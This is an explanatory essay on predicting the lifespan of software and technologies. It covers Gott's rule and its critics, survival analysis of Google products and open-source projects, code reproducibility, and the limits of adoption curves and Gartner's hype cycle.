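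To distinguish these cases, *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) suggests plotting the number of survivors against age on different scales. If the points form a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, the hazard is constant and age doesn't help predict remaining life. If they form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, survival follows a power law, such as the Pareto distribution, and expected remaining life increases with age.

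Facts stored in a knowledge graph, a database of links between things, also show the Lindy effect. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) found that older facts were less likely than newer ones to be superseded. The best-fitting curve was a log-normal, whose hazard rises to a peak and then falls, and most of the observed lifespans in every group of facts were in the falling part. The paper attributes the good fit to mixing facts with different typical lifespans, which is another case of winnowing. The pattern may not hold for tools, though, and a very new item may face a rising hazard for a while before the Lindy effect begins.

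### Gott's rule

In 1969 J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He assumed that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, so it was equally likely to fall at any point in the Wall's total life. It therefore had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half, when between a quarter and three quarters of the Wall's life had passed. This meant a 50% chance that the Wall would stand for between two years and eight months and 24 years more. It came down 20 years after his visit, and Gott published the method in *Nature* in 1993.

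The same argument gives the chance that a thing of age *a* will last at least a further time *f*. If its total lifespan is *T*, the fraction of its life already over is *a*/*T*, and Gott assumes that this fraction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The thing lasts long enough if *T* is at least *a* + *f*, which means that the fraction is no larger than *a*/(*a* + *f*). A number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 has exactly that probability of being that small or smaller. So:

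chance of lasting at least *f* more years = *a*/(*a* + *f*)

A hazard of 1/*t* gives the same result, so Gott's rule is the median version of the Lindy effect. The table compares Fortran, which is 69 years old in 2026, with a two-year-old tool.

| Horizon | Fortran, age 69 | Tool, age 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 87% | 17% |
| 100 years | 41% | 2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 0.2% |

The calculation uses only age, so the forecaster has to decide what to measure the age of. The Fortran 90 standard, which changed the language considerably, came out in 1991. A forecaster who treats that as the start of today's language would use an age of 35 and get 26% at one hundred years and 3% at one thousand. The age and the forecast also have to refer to the same condition. People have used Fortran for 69 years, which may help predict whether anyone will use it in 2126 but is little help in predicting whether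 it will matter to many people.

Gott's rule puts something's remaining life, with 95% confidence, between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. He tested it on the 44 New York plays running on the day his article appeared. Ord reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within their predicted ranges. Of 313 world leaders in power on the day of the article, 94% were within theirs.

These results support the rule less than they seem to. The range for the musical *Cats* ran from 100 days to 415 years, and almost any guess that wide would have succeeded. Ord also shows that the rule is well calibrated whatever the pattern of lifespans. If somebody estimated every person's remaining life once a year, always guessing the person's present age, half the guesses would be too low, including nearly all those for children, and half too high, including nearly all those for old people. Human lifespans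 fit Gott's 95% ranges about 96% of the time, although they show no Lindy effect. A good score on a random sample of cases therefore doesn't show that the rule is accurate for any one of them.

### Caves's objection

The physicist Carlton Caves argued in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that Gott's rule holds only for things with no natural time scale. His simplest example is a woman turning 50. The rule gives her a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150, because it leaves out the fact that human lives last about eighty years.

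Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, restated the argument with a baseball crowd. About half the people at a game are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give a 60-year-old in the crowd an even chance of reaching 120. Gott's assumption is reasonable for a forecaster who knows that something exists but not how old it is. Once its age is known, the forecaster should rule out the lifespans it has already exceeded and keep the relative chances of the longer ones unchanged. This leads to Gott's rule only if the forecaster began by giving a total lifespan *T* a probability proportional to 1/*T*², a distribution with no typical lifespan.

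In 1993 Gott applied the rule to the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, and got a 50% chance that it would publish for another 123 years and a 20% chance of another 492. Caves replied that a journal's management and people's loyalty to it change over a generation or a human lifetime. As an illustration he assumed that an established journal faces a constant hazard of 1/60 a year, which lowers *Nature*'s chances to 13% for another 123 years and about 1 in 3,600 for another 492. He added a compromise in which the hazard falls with age, but more slowly than in Gott's rule. The hazard at age *t* is then 1/√(60*t*) a year, and *Nature*'s chances become 31% and 3%.

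Using a 60-year scale for Fortran shows how much the forecast depends on that assumption, though nobody has established that 60 years is the right scale for a programming language.

| Horizon | Gott's rule | Constant 60-year scale | Caves's compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| 100 years | 41% | 19% | 30% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | about 6 in 100 million | 0.2% |

Gott's rule and the constant scale give similar survival probabilities at ten years but differ about a millionfold at one thousand. The agreement at ten years is partly a coincidence. Under Gott's rule, a 69-year-old language faces a hazard of 1/69 a year, close to the constant scale's 1/60. With a 20-year scale, the ten-year figure would be 61%. The constant scale is also unsuitable for a new tool, since it would give the tool the same 85% chance of lasting ten years as Fortran. Caves meant it only for established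 journals, because new ones face many early dangers.

Baseball provided a test of Gott's rule with an obvious time scale. In 1996 Gott told The New York Times reporter James Glanz that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win it again between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Caves calculated that Gott's rule had given them a 10% chance of winning by then, against 26% if every major-league team had the same chance each year. He made the same comparison for the Chicago Cubs, who had not won since 1908. In 2008 Gott's rule gave them about a 7% chance of winning within eight years, against 24% for equal chances, and they won in 2016. Two wins prove little, but both came early by Gott's reckoning, as one would expect if a long losing streak is mostly bad luck.

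### Replies from Gott and his defenders

Caves also collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. For each of the six that were more than ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not reach twice its age. The odds were two to one in Gott's favour, so Gott's rule implied that he could expect to win $3,000 in total. Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) reports Gott's reply that he didn't bet and that the choice of dogs was biased. Gott said that his rule would work for a dog picked at random from the 24, and he expected his 95% range to hold for about 95% of them. By the middle of 2008 all six old dogs had died, and none had reached twice its age.

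Gott's answer about random dogs is correct, but it doesn't justify the forecast for Fortran, because nobody picks Fortran at random from a list of languages. People ask how long it will last because it is old, just as Caves picked the six dogs because they were old. Conversely, programmers tend to ask about a two-year-old tool because it is new. Gott warned against using the rule on a friend's marriage a minute after the vows, since the guests are there to see it begin.

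The fullest defence of Gott is by the philosophers Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They argue that Gott recommended the rule only where there is no information about how long such things last, although they admit that he sometimes forgot this. Their example is a park visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees one that has been shooting for minutes and another that has been shooting for years. It would be remarkable if the older one stopped while the visitor watched, but no surprise if the newer one did. With no other information, the visitor should therefore expect the older geyser to go on for longer.

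Gott's derivation gives a lifespan *T* a starting probability proportional to 1/*T*, then multiplies by another 1/*T* for the chance of finding the thing at exactly its present age. Caves objected that long-lived things are more likely to be around when somebody looks, which adds a factor of *T*. This cancels the second 1/*T*, so the present age only rules out shorter lifespans. Monton and Kierland reply that Gott's starting probabilities can describe things that exist now, in which case those probabilities already include the extra factor. They add that the cancellation also assumes that things start at random times and that observers are equally likely to come across them at any stage, and either assumption can be false.

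This reply shows that Gott's rule is a permissible starting point, but not a required one. Caves agrees that the rule is the best bet when nobody can identify a time scale. Monton and Kierland agree that anyone who can identify one should use other starting probabilities. In many such cases they still expect a greater present age to mean a longer remaining life, but to a lesser degree than under Gott's rule, and they call this a Gott-like shift. For example, a marriage that has lasted for years will probably outlast one that began two weeks ago, but no marriage will last for centuries. For software, then, the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone knows enough to identify a time scale.

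*Against the Copernicans*, by the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007), raises another objection. Suppose Fortran is 69 and a new tool is two. Gott's rule gives the tool a 17% chance of lasting another ten years. But the state of affairs "Fortran and the tool are both in use" is also two years old, so the rule gives it 17% as well. Together, the two figures imply that Fortran is certain to last ten years if the tool does, which is absurd. In the comments, a reader named gus replied that the rule applies to a single thing about which nothing else is known, and that a combination of two things cannot have the same starting probabilities as each of them separately. The rule gives Fortran an 87% chance, so if the two fates are independent, the chance that both last is 87% of 17%, or about 15%. The reply removes the contradiction, but it also means that a forecaster cannot apply the rule to every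 state of affairs that has an age.

Weatherson also offered to bet against the rule on two technologies. The World Wide Web was about 15 years old in 2007, and Gott's rule gave it slightly less than an even chance of surviving until 2025. The iPhone had been on sale for about three weeks, so the rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting more than three weeks longer. Both are still in use in 2026. The web's survival doesn't count against the rule, but the iPhone's does, since the rule gave the iPhone only about a 0.3% chance of lasting this long. Another reader, jim, objected that the moment was special in each case. This was surely right for the iPhone, which had just gone on sale. Weatherson replied that if ordinary knowledge of that kind makes the rule inapplicable, the rule applies almost nowhere.

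In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) called the argument self-refuting, but in 2005 Monton added a note saying he now thought it mostly right. *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) rejects Gott's arguments as flawed and contradictory, but finds one of his conclusions plausible and shows that it is mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule for the urn.

The philosopher Elliott Sober made the practical objection that most biologists, if told to use Gott's rule in the absence of data, would go out and get some. Monton and Kierland quote this objection but reject it as unhelpful for processes on which data are hard to get, such as the future of intelligent life. Data on software are much easier to collect, because thousands of programs have already fallen out of use.

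## Measuring how long software survives

Estimating a base rate for software survival requires a list of programs, with the date each one began and, if it has ended, the date it ended. Programs that are still running matter as much as those that have ended, but many published lifespans leave them out.

### The mistake of counting only closed products

In March 2013 Google announced that it would close Google Reader, a service for following blogs and news sites. A week later it launched a note-taking service called Google Keep. Charles Arthur of *The Guardian* found that 39 products Google had already shut had lasted 1,459 days on average. His headline suggested that Keep would probably last until March 2017. Google still runs Keep in 2026.

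Arthur's average covers only products that closed, so it cannot show how likely a product is to close. Suppose a company launches 1,000 products on the same day, each with a constant hazard of 0.05 a year, which gives a mean lifespan of 20 years. Ten years later, the closed products will have lasted 4.6 years on average. With a hazard of 0.01, the mean lifespan is 100 years, yet the closed products will have lasted 4.9 years on average. The two averages are almost the same because they mostly reflect the ten years of observation.

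Journalists kept making the same calculation. The Next Web's *Average life of a dead Google product is just four years* (2019) reported a figure of 4.1 years, when Google had closed more than 150 products. On his blog *The Shape of Code*, Derek Jones fitted a curve to the lifespans of 134 dead Google services and got a half-life of about 1,500 days, also 4.1 years. For mainframe software of the 1990s he got 2,600 days. The Google half-life is the time by which half of the closed services had closed. It leaves out services that were still running, so a typical new service may last much longer. Jones had found only these two sets of software lifespans and asked his readers for more.

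### A survival estimate by hand

Statisticians call a case censored if it was still going when the data ended. *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (Robinson, Koulecar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a project that begins one month before a study closes and continues afterwards. Recording its lifespan as one month would be wrong, but leaving it out would discard the fact that it survived for a month.

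The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, published in 1958. It counts each censored case as a survivor for as long as researchers observed it, then drops it from the calculation. The estimated chance of surviving to age *t* is:

*S*(*t*) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ

Here *p*₁ is the share of cases that survive the first year, *p*₂ is the share of those still under observation that survive the second, and so on.

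In an invented example of ten software tools, five closed at ages 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the other five are still in use at ages 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10.

| Age in years | Tools under observation | Closures | Share surviving | Estimated survival to this age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 55% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 37% |

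Only seven tools are left at age three, because two have closed and a third is two years old. The survival estimate first falls below half at eight years, so that is the median lifespan. Averaging only the closed tools gives 3.8 years, less than half as long, because it leaves out the tools still in use. Five of the ten tools are still in use, but putting survival to age eight at 50% would be too high, because three of those five are younger than eight and some may close before they reach it.

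The last step is based on only three tools, so one closure cuts the estimate by a third. The method also assumes that newer tools will face the same risk of closure at each age as older ones did. If a company now closes tools sooner than it used to, the estimate will be too high.

### 350 Google products

Gwern Branwen's *Predicting Google closures* applied this method to Google. Branwen, an independent researcher, started with Arthur's 39 closed products and added more than 300 others, both active and closed, from lists of closures, Wikipedia and Google's own history. When he stopped collecting on 1 April 2013, he had 350 products, and Google had closed or announced a closing date for 123 of them (35%). A separate count by someone named Weber found that Google had cancelled 90 of 251 products (36%).

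The median lifespan was 2,824 days (about 7.7 years), nearly twice Arthur's average. The 95% confidence interval started at 2,095 days and had no upper limit because too few products had closed to set one. A Kaplan–Meier median always equals the lifespan of a case that ended, and here that case was Google Reader, whose closure had prompted the study.

The 350 products had an average age of 1,511 days, or about 1,450 product-years in total, so the 123 closures amount to a rate of about 8.5% a year.

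Branwen then used a Cox model, a regression that estimates how much each feature multiplies the hazard.

| Feature | Multiplies the risk of closure by | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Social networking | 1.92 | Yes |
| Acquired from another company | 1.18 | No |
| Open source | 1.11 | No |
| Earns money directly | 0.82 | No |
| Launched before 2005 | 0.37 | Narrowly not |

Products with more web search hits were also at lower risk, but Branwen counted the hits in April 2013, after many products had closed. He suspected that the closures had affected the counts. He concluded that a product was safer if it earned money and if Google had built it in-house. Both ideas are plausible, but the estimates could easily be due to chance.

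The Cox model classified 72% of the 350 products correctly, only slightly better than the 65% that would have come from guessing that Google had closed none of them. When Branwen refitted the model to random resamples of the data, it scored between 68% and 73%. That range overstates the model's accuracy, because he tested it on the full list, including products he had used to fit it.

Many of the closures also came in a single burst. Larry Page became Google's chief executive in April 2011 and promised "more wood behind fewer arrows", and Google then closed more than 30 products in each of 2011 and 2012. A forecaster using only the closures up to 2010 would have seen no sign of this.

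### The predictions for March 2018

Branwen used the model to estimate the chance that each of 15 products would survive another five years, and added his own guesses. He later recorded the outcomes.

| Product | Model | Branwen's guess | Survived to March 2018? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdSense | 100% | 99% | Yes |
| Blogger | 100% | 80% | Yes |
| Gmail | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| Search | 96% | 100% | Yes |
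| Translate | 92% | 95% | Yes |
| Scholar | 92% | 85% | Yes |
| Alerts | 89% | 70% | Yes |
| Google+ | 79% | 85% | Yes |
| Analytics | 76% | 97% | Yes |
| Chrome | 70% | 95% | Yes |
| Calendar | 66% | 95% | Yes |
| Docs | 63% | 95% | Yes |
| Voice | 44% | 50% | Yes |
| FeedBurner | 43% | 35% | Yes |
| Project Glass | 37% | 50% | No |

Brier scores calculated from the table are 0.083 for the model and 0.074 for Branwen's guesses. Giving every product a 100% chance of surviving would have scored 0.067, better than both. The model expected between 11 and 12 survivors, and there were 14.

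The predictions look better against a null model that gives every product the same chance of survival. At a shutdown rate of 8.5% a year, any Google product has about a 65% chance of lasting five years, and giving all 15 that chance scores 0.14. The predictions therefore contained some information about which products were safer than average. But most of the 15 were products that Branwen found interesting, including several of Google's best known, and predicting no change for a company's main products is hard to beat over five years.

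The outcomes also depend on Branwen's lenient rule of counting a product as alive until Google closed it, even if Google had neglected it. FeedBurner, a service for publishing blog feeds, had lost major functions by 2013. Google+ was still open at the deadline, but Google closed it to the public about a year later, in April 2019.

Branwen also listed the ten living products that the model ranked as safest, without recording what became of them. Public records show that at least one, the photo service Picasa, has failed. It was fourth on the list. Google replaced it with Google Photos and retired its web albums on 1 May 2016. Branwen had doubted Picasa's place on the list because Google was neglecting the service.

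### Abandoned open-source projects

Open-source projects are easier to study in bulk, because their developers publish every change with its date. But developers rarely announce that a project has ended, so researchers have to define abandonment themselves.

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) counts a project as abandoned when all its main developers have been gone for at least a year. The main developers are the smallest group who had written most of at least half the files. The study took the 500 most popular projects in each of six language groups on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and kept 1,932 of the 3,000 after removing those with unsuitable records. Of the projects it kept, 57% had only one main developer.

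By this definition, 315 projects (16%) lost all their core developers at some point. New core developers, usually one per project, later took over 128 of them (41%), usually within a year. That left 187 projects, or about 10% of the sample, without a core team. Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 of the developers who had taken over. Just over half of those who gave a reason for doing so said they were using the software themselves. Their most common complaints were a lack of time and the difficulty of getting permission to change the original code.

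The 16% is probably too low because the sample left out projects already labelled as unmaintained. Avelino and colleagues also counted a developer as gone only if the project's latest change came at least a year after that developer's last change. Taken literally, this rule misses a project that stopped changing when its only developer left.

Robinson and colleagues repeated an earlier study of 2,066 popular Python projects, following them from May 2005 to the start of 2018. They counted a project as dead if data running into 2019 showed no changes after that date. About 38% of the projects had died, and the other 62% were censored.

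Projects that published major releases had about a 65% chance of surviving 120 months (the study used months of 28 days), while those without major releases had less than a 20% chance of surviving to the end of the study. The chance was about 60% for projects with more than 20 contributors and 20% for those with smaller teams. The Cox model estimated that the risk for small teams was 19.3 times that for large ones, but the earlier study had estimated 5.95 times from the same dataset. Robinson and colleagues warned that the model assumes the ratio between the two groups' risks stays constant over time, which was not true of these projects.

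These traits would also be less useful for forecasting than they look. A project that survives for ten years has more time to attract its twenty-first contributor or publish a major release than one that dies after six months, so some of the association arises because survival leads to the trait. A fairer test would record each project's number of contributors at, say, the end of its first year and then track how much longer it survives.

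The largest sample comes from Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*. They used language models to identify 18,247 scientific projects from the descriptions in their code repositories. They counted a project as abandoned after six months without a change, and about 64% were abandoned by that rule. Counting only the first 15 years of each project's life, the average survival was 6.4 years. Code written for a single publication averaged 3.9 years, and general scientific infrastructure averaged 7.4 years. Scientific projects had an 8% lower risk of abandonment than other projects of similar size and starting date.

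The 6.4-year figure is too high as a base rate for all scientific software. To get into the sample, a project needed more than 300 changes, at least three contributors and a change made after November 2018. A project that ran from 2005 to 2012 could not qualify, so the older projects in the sample are all long-lived. This survivorship bias may also explain why Malviya Thakur and colleagues found, to their surprise, that newer projects had a much higher risk of abandonment. They suggested that open-source culture had changed, but the entry criteria alone would make newer projects look more likely to be abandoned. The comparison with non-scientific projects is more reliable, because both groups had to meet the same criteria.

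An earlier study by Hasselbring and colleagues included one-off scripts that accompany papers, and found that the median computational science repository lasted 15 days.

| Study | What counts as the end | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|
| Branwen, Google products | Google closes the product or sets a closing date | 35% |
| Avelino and colleagues | All core developers gone for a year | 16%, or 10% without the revived projects |
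| Robinson and colleagues | No change between the start of 2018 and the end of the data in 2019 | 38% |
| Malviya Thakur and colleagues | No change for six months | 64% |

The shares in the table are not comparable because the samples, periods and definitions all differ. A project updated every eight months would be alive under the Robinson rule but abandoned under the six-month rule. None of the definitions measures use, and people may rely for years on a finished program that nobody changes.

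### Whether the risk falls with age

If software shows the Lindy effect, its hazard should fall with age, at least across a group of programs. Branwen thought he had found this in Google's products. He expected a constant hazard to give a straight line, but his survival curve levelled off after about 2,000 days, so he concluded that products face the highest risk early in life.

But a constant hazard gives a straight line only on a logarithmic vertical axis. On the linear axis Branwen used, the curve flattens anyway, because the same percentage of a shrinking group is a smaller number each year. A constant hazard of 8.5% a year would also give a median lifespan of about 2,980 days, close to the 2,824 he found. The hazard for the products he studied may still have fallen, but the flattening isn't enough to show it. Branwen also pointed out that products old enough to be on the flat part of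 the curve came from Google's early years, when it may have treated them differently.

Jones reached nearly the opposite conclusion. An exponential curve, the shape that a constant hazard produces, fitted the lifetimes of the dead Google services well, except that Google closed fewer very young services than the curve predicted. But his data left out every surviving service, so they can't show how the hazard changes with age either.

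The open-source evidence is also unclear. Avelino and colleagues found that 59% of abandonments happened in a project's first two years. But every project in their sample had at least two years of history, while fewer had six or seven, so they had fewer chances to observe late abandonments. Robinson and colleagues found that survival among projects with major releases stopped falling after about 120 months, which is consistent with a falling hazard, but few projects were still under observation by then. A constant-hazard model fitted to the same projects gave 55% survival at 150 months, which implies about 62% at 120 months, close to the 65% they observed.

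As with Fortran, the choice of hazard matters most in long-range forecasts. At a constant hazard of 8.5% a year, a Google product has about a 43% chance of lasting ten years and about 2 chances in 10,000 of lasting a hundred. The oldest product in Branwen's data was under 16 years old, so the data cannot show whether the hundred-year figure is far too low.

None of these studies covers programming languages. Testing whether their hazard falls would require a list of every language released in, say, the 1970s, including the forgotten ones, and the date people stopped using each one.

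### Whether old code still runs

A language can remain popular while programs written in it stop working. Python 3, released in 2008, replaced Python 2's print instruction with a print function and renamed a common command for counting through a range of numbers. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) uses these changes to show how a small scientific program can fail a few years after it is written. A forecast in 2008 that people would still be using Python in 2026 was right, but a program from that year using the old print instruction will usually fail under today's Python unless somebody edits it.

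Fortran has changed more cautiously. According to *The State of Fortran* (2022), many projects written to decades-old standards are still in use, largely unchanged since their first release. Old Fortran code can therefore survive, but these examples include only programs that people still use, so they do not show what share of the Fortran programs of 1980 would still run.

The journal ReScience, which publishes attempts to repeat computational research, tried to test whether old scientific code in general still runs. Its *Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge* invited researchers to take the code behind an article they had published before 2010 and run it on a modern computer with as few changes as possible. The organisers expected most attempts to fail, and warned that the first problem might be finding the code.

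The results were better than they had feared. By late August 2020, 35 researchers had entered 43 articles and written 28 reports. The journal had accepted 13 of the reports, 11 of which described a success. Someone who appears to be one of the organisers wrote on Slashdot's *Will Your Code Run Ten Years From Now?* (2020) that most participants had managed to run their code, though "not without pain".

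But 11 out of 13 isn't a base rate for old scientific code. Across all 43 entries, the success rate would have been 26% if the other 30 had failed and 95% if they had succeeded. The participants were also volunteers running their own programs, and researchers who had lost their code had less reason to enter.

*[not Rp] Reproducibility of 'Poincare dodecahedral space parameter estimates'* (2020) describes one of the failures, which involved code for studying the shape of the universe. The code, its libraries and the input data were all still freely available online, but the author could not easily reproduce the original results, so open code does not guarantee that a program will still work.

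Much younger code can fail too. *Sustainable computational science* (2017) describes a research group committed to reproducible work that struggled to repeat its own results from two years earlier. Information-retrieval researchers, who study search engines, retested a set of programs designed to reproduce published results with a single script. After four years, most no longer did so. Such programs depend on other people's libraries, and a change in any of them can stop the program working. *Sustainable computational science* concludes that today's technology can keep code running for the long term only under restrictions on languages and libraries that would be impractical for research.

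Recreating the old computer environment is often easier than updating the program. The organiser who posted on Slashdot ran a 32-year-old Apple II program on a vintage Apple IIe. The journalist James Fallows, whom Branwen quotes, could still use Lotus Agenda, a personal organiser discontinued nearly 20 years earlier, by running an old operating system inside a modern Mac. Fallows pointed out that Google Reader users couldn't do this, because the service ran on Google's computers and users had no copy to keep.

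## What early adoption can and cannot show

Early popularity is weak evidence that a tool will matter later. People tend to rely on it because a tool released last year has almost no history to judge by, so they look at downloads, job adverts or the stars that programmers give to projects on GitHub. But a tool that will end up with a hundred thousand users can grow almost as fast at first as one that will end up with a million. And if few new tools last, most of the popular ones will fade too.

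### Growth before the ceiling

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve. It speeds up while existing users bring in new ones, then slows as the tool runs out of people who might want it. The best-known curve of this kind is the logistic curve, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, use to explain why such forecasts fail:

growth per year = *k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

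Here *y* is the number of users now, *k* is the growth rate at the start, and *L* is the ceiling, which the number of users approaches but never passes. The factor in brackets slows growth near the ceiling. For a tool with 1,000 users, the factor is 0.99 if the ceiling is 100,000 and 0.999 if the ceiling is a million, so the growth rates differ by less than 1%.

The table shows two hypothetical tools that start with 100 users each. With no limit on users, both would double every year, but tool A can reach at most 100,000 users and tool B at most a million.

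| Year | Users of tool A | Users of tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 794 | 799 |
| 5 | 3,104 | 3,190 |
| 8 | 20,400 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 50,600 | 92,900 |
| 15 | 97,000 | 766,000 |
| 20 | 99,900 | 991,000 |

After five years, the two tools' user counts differ by less than 3%, which is probably smaller than the error in counting the users. After twenty years, tool B has about ten times as many users as tool A.

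Perfect data would separate these two tools only because growth under the logistic formula slows slightly from the first day. Sandberg and colleagues also consider curves on which growth does not slow until a tool reaches half its ceiling. On these curves, tools whose ceilings differ by a factor of ten follow identical paths until the one with the lower ceiling reaches half of it, so earlier data cannot tell them apart. Early data can also mislead when early users differ from later ones. If the people who try a language in its first years are those who enjoy trying languages, their enthusiasm does not predict what everyone else will do.

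Forecasters who fit an S-curve to early data usually put the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that the fitted midpoint tends to fall close to the present, and the fitted ceiling close to twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same bias and attributes it to the fitting programs, which flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow. In July 2020, researchers using a logistic model forecast that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people in all. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases as they forecast.

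Extending the early growth rate leads to the opposite mistake. At year five, someone who expected tool A to keep doubling would forecast about 3.2 million users for year fifteen, 33 times too many. A fitted curve with the usual bias would put the ceiling at about 6,200, which is 16 times too low for tool A and about 160 times too low for tool B. Sandberg and colleagues therefore recommend treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth will slow early.

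Estimates improve once growth has clearly begun to slow, but by then there is less left to forecast. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) shows that data from only the early and middle stages of growth leave an extremely wide range of possible ceilings. In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024), a logistic curve fitted to American oil production by traditional methods gives the final total to within 2.8%, with 95% confidence, but the data already covered 85% of the curve.

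Outside knowledge can help forecasters estimate a curve's ceiling sooner. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy points from the first half of a curve whose ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they did not know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, though, because they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, which gives an average of 1 without any data.

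Even a forecaster who knew a tool's maximum level of adoption would not know how long the tool would last, because people often abandon tools and a logistic curve does not model that decline.

### How much a burst of enthusiasm is worth

Even if early enthusiasm really does go with lasting success, an acclaimed tool may still be likely to fail. Suppose that 1 in 100 new tools is still in wide use thirty years later. Suppose also that a burst of early enthusiasm greets 80% of the tools that last and only 10% of the others. These numbers are invented, and they make enthusiasm a fairly good signal. For 10,000 new tools, they give:

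| | Acclaimed early | Not acclaimed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in wide use after 30 years | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not in wide use | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,070 acclaimed tools, 80 last, so an acclaimed tool has about a 7.5% chance of lasting. That is over thirty times the chance for a tool that nobody noticed (0.2%), so the acclaimed tool is clearly the better choice of the two. But a prediction that an acclaimed tool will last would still be wrong more than nine times in ten. An acclaimed tool would have an even chance of lasting only if fewer than 1 in 100 of the tools that fail were acclaimed.

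Survivorship bias makes early excitement look more reliable than it is. Someone who looks back at the 100 tools that lasted will find that people were excited about 80 of them from the start. They may overlook the 990 tools that also excited people early on but failed, because failures are harder to remember.

The answer also depends heavily on the base rate, which falls as the horizon lengthens. If 1 in 10 new tools lasted thirty years, an acclaimed tool would have a 47% chance of doing so. If only 1 in 10,000 lasted a hundred years, the same acclaim would raise a tool's chance to about 1 in 1,250. Published survival rates for open-source projects are far higher than 1 in 100, but most of the studies behind them counted only projects that had already become popular or active.

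### The record of the hype cycle

Hardly anyone records enthusiasm for new technologies at the time, so there are few real figures for that table. The nearest thing to a dated record is the hype cycle, a chart that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. Gartner's analysts place each technology on a curve that climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rises gradually to a "plateau of productivity", where the technology is in ordinary use.

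The technologies on the first chart had very different futures. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the investor Michael Mullany, notes that object-oriented programming has become so common that people no longer remark on it, while emergent computing has disappeared from public view. Speech recognition, which seemed almost ready in 1995, took decades longer. The same chart showed video conferencing and virtual reality heading for the trough, according to Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022). Video conferencing is now routine in offices, but virtual reality headsets are still a niche product.

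Mullany wrote his article because he could not find anyone who had gone back to check the charts. He found that few technologies had gone through an identifiable cycle, and that most of the important technologies adopted since 2000 had not appeared on the charts early in their lives. The Economist extended his work in August 2024 with *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, which estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread adoption. About six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. Other technologies, such as cloud computing and social media, spread widely without a boom and bust.

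If both estimates describe the same group, then about 50 of every 100 technologies fall into the trough, and about 20 of those recover. The other 50 either skip the trough or have not reached it. Disappointment is therefore also a poor guide, since a technology in the trough has roughly a 40% chance of recovering. That figure is much too high for new technologies in general, because Gartner's analysts had already picked these as worth watching.

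The underlying data are also subjective. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examined 46 energy technologies on Gartner's charts from 2003 to 2009. It compared the positions of three of them, including solar panels, with counts of news articles and online searches. The paper strongly criticised Gartner's method and called for positions based on a mathematical model. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) also found inconsistencies in Gartner's own databases. A Gartner analyst acknowledges in *Understanding the Hype Cycle* that a technology sometimes enters the trough and never comes out.

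Non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain records of who owns something such as a digital picture, are a clear case of enthusiasm that faded. Gartner put them at the peak of expectations in its 2021 chart. Three years later, The Economist named Web3, the wider movement to rebuild the web on blockchains, as an example of a technology that went from euphoria to panic without a meaningful recovery. Web3 could still recover, as video conferencing did, but anyone who relied on the excitement of 2021 to forecast three years ahead would have been wrong.

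Analysts neglected the smartphone at first, although people were already buying BlackBerrys. The technology writer David Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared on Gartner's chart in 2006, already on the upward slope after the trough, with no earlier peak. A reader of every chart from 1995 to 2005 would have had no warning of the product that changed computing most in the following decade.

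### What programmers choose, and why

There is better evidence about how people choose programming languages. In *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption*, Meyerovich and Rabkin (2013) studied more than 200,000 projects created between 2000 and 2010 on SourceForge, then the main site for open-source software, along with several surveys of programmers. The data are old, and GitHub has long since replaced SourceForge, but few studies of the subject have been as broad.

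The top six languages had 75% of the SourceForge projects, and the top twenty had 95%. The many remaining languages had very few users, most of them concentrated in a few kinds of work. Even in that work, the generally popular languages were usually more common. Fortran and assembly were exceptions, with far more use in their specialities than their overall popularity would suggest. Meyerovich and Rabkin thought that both had once been general-purpose languages and had kept a niche as they declined.

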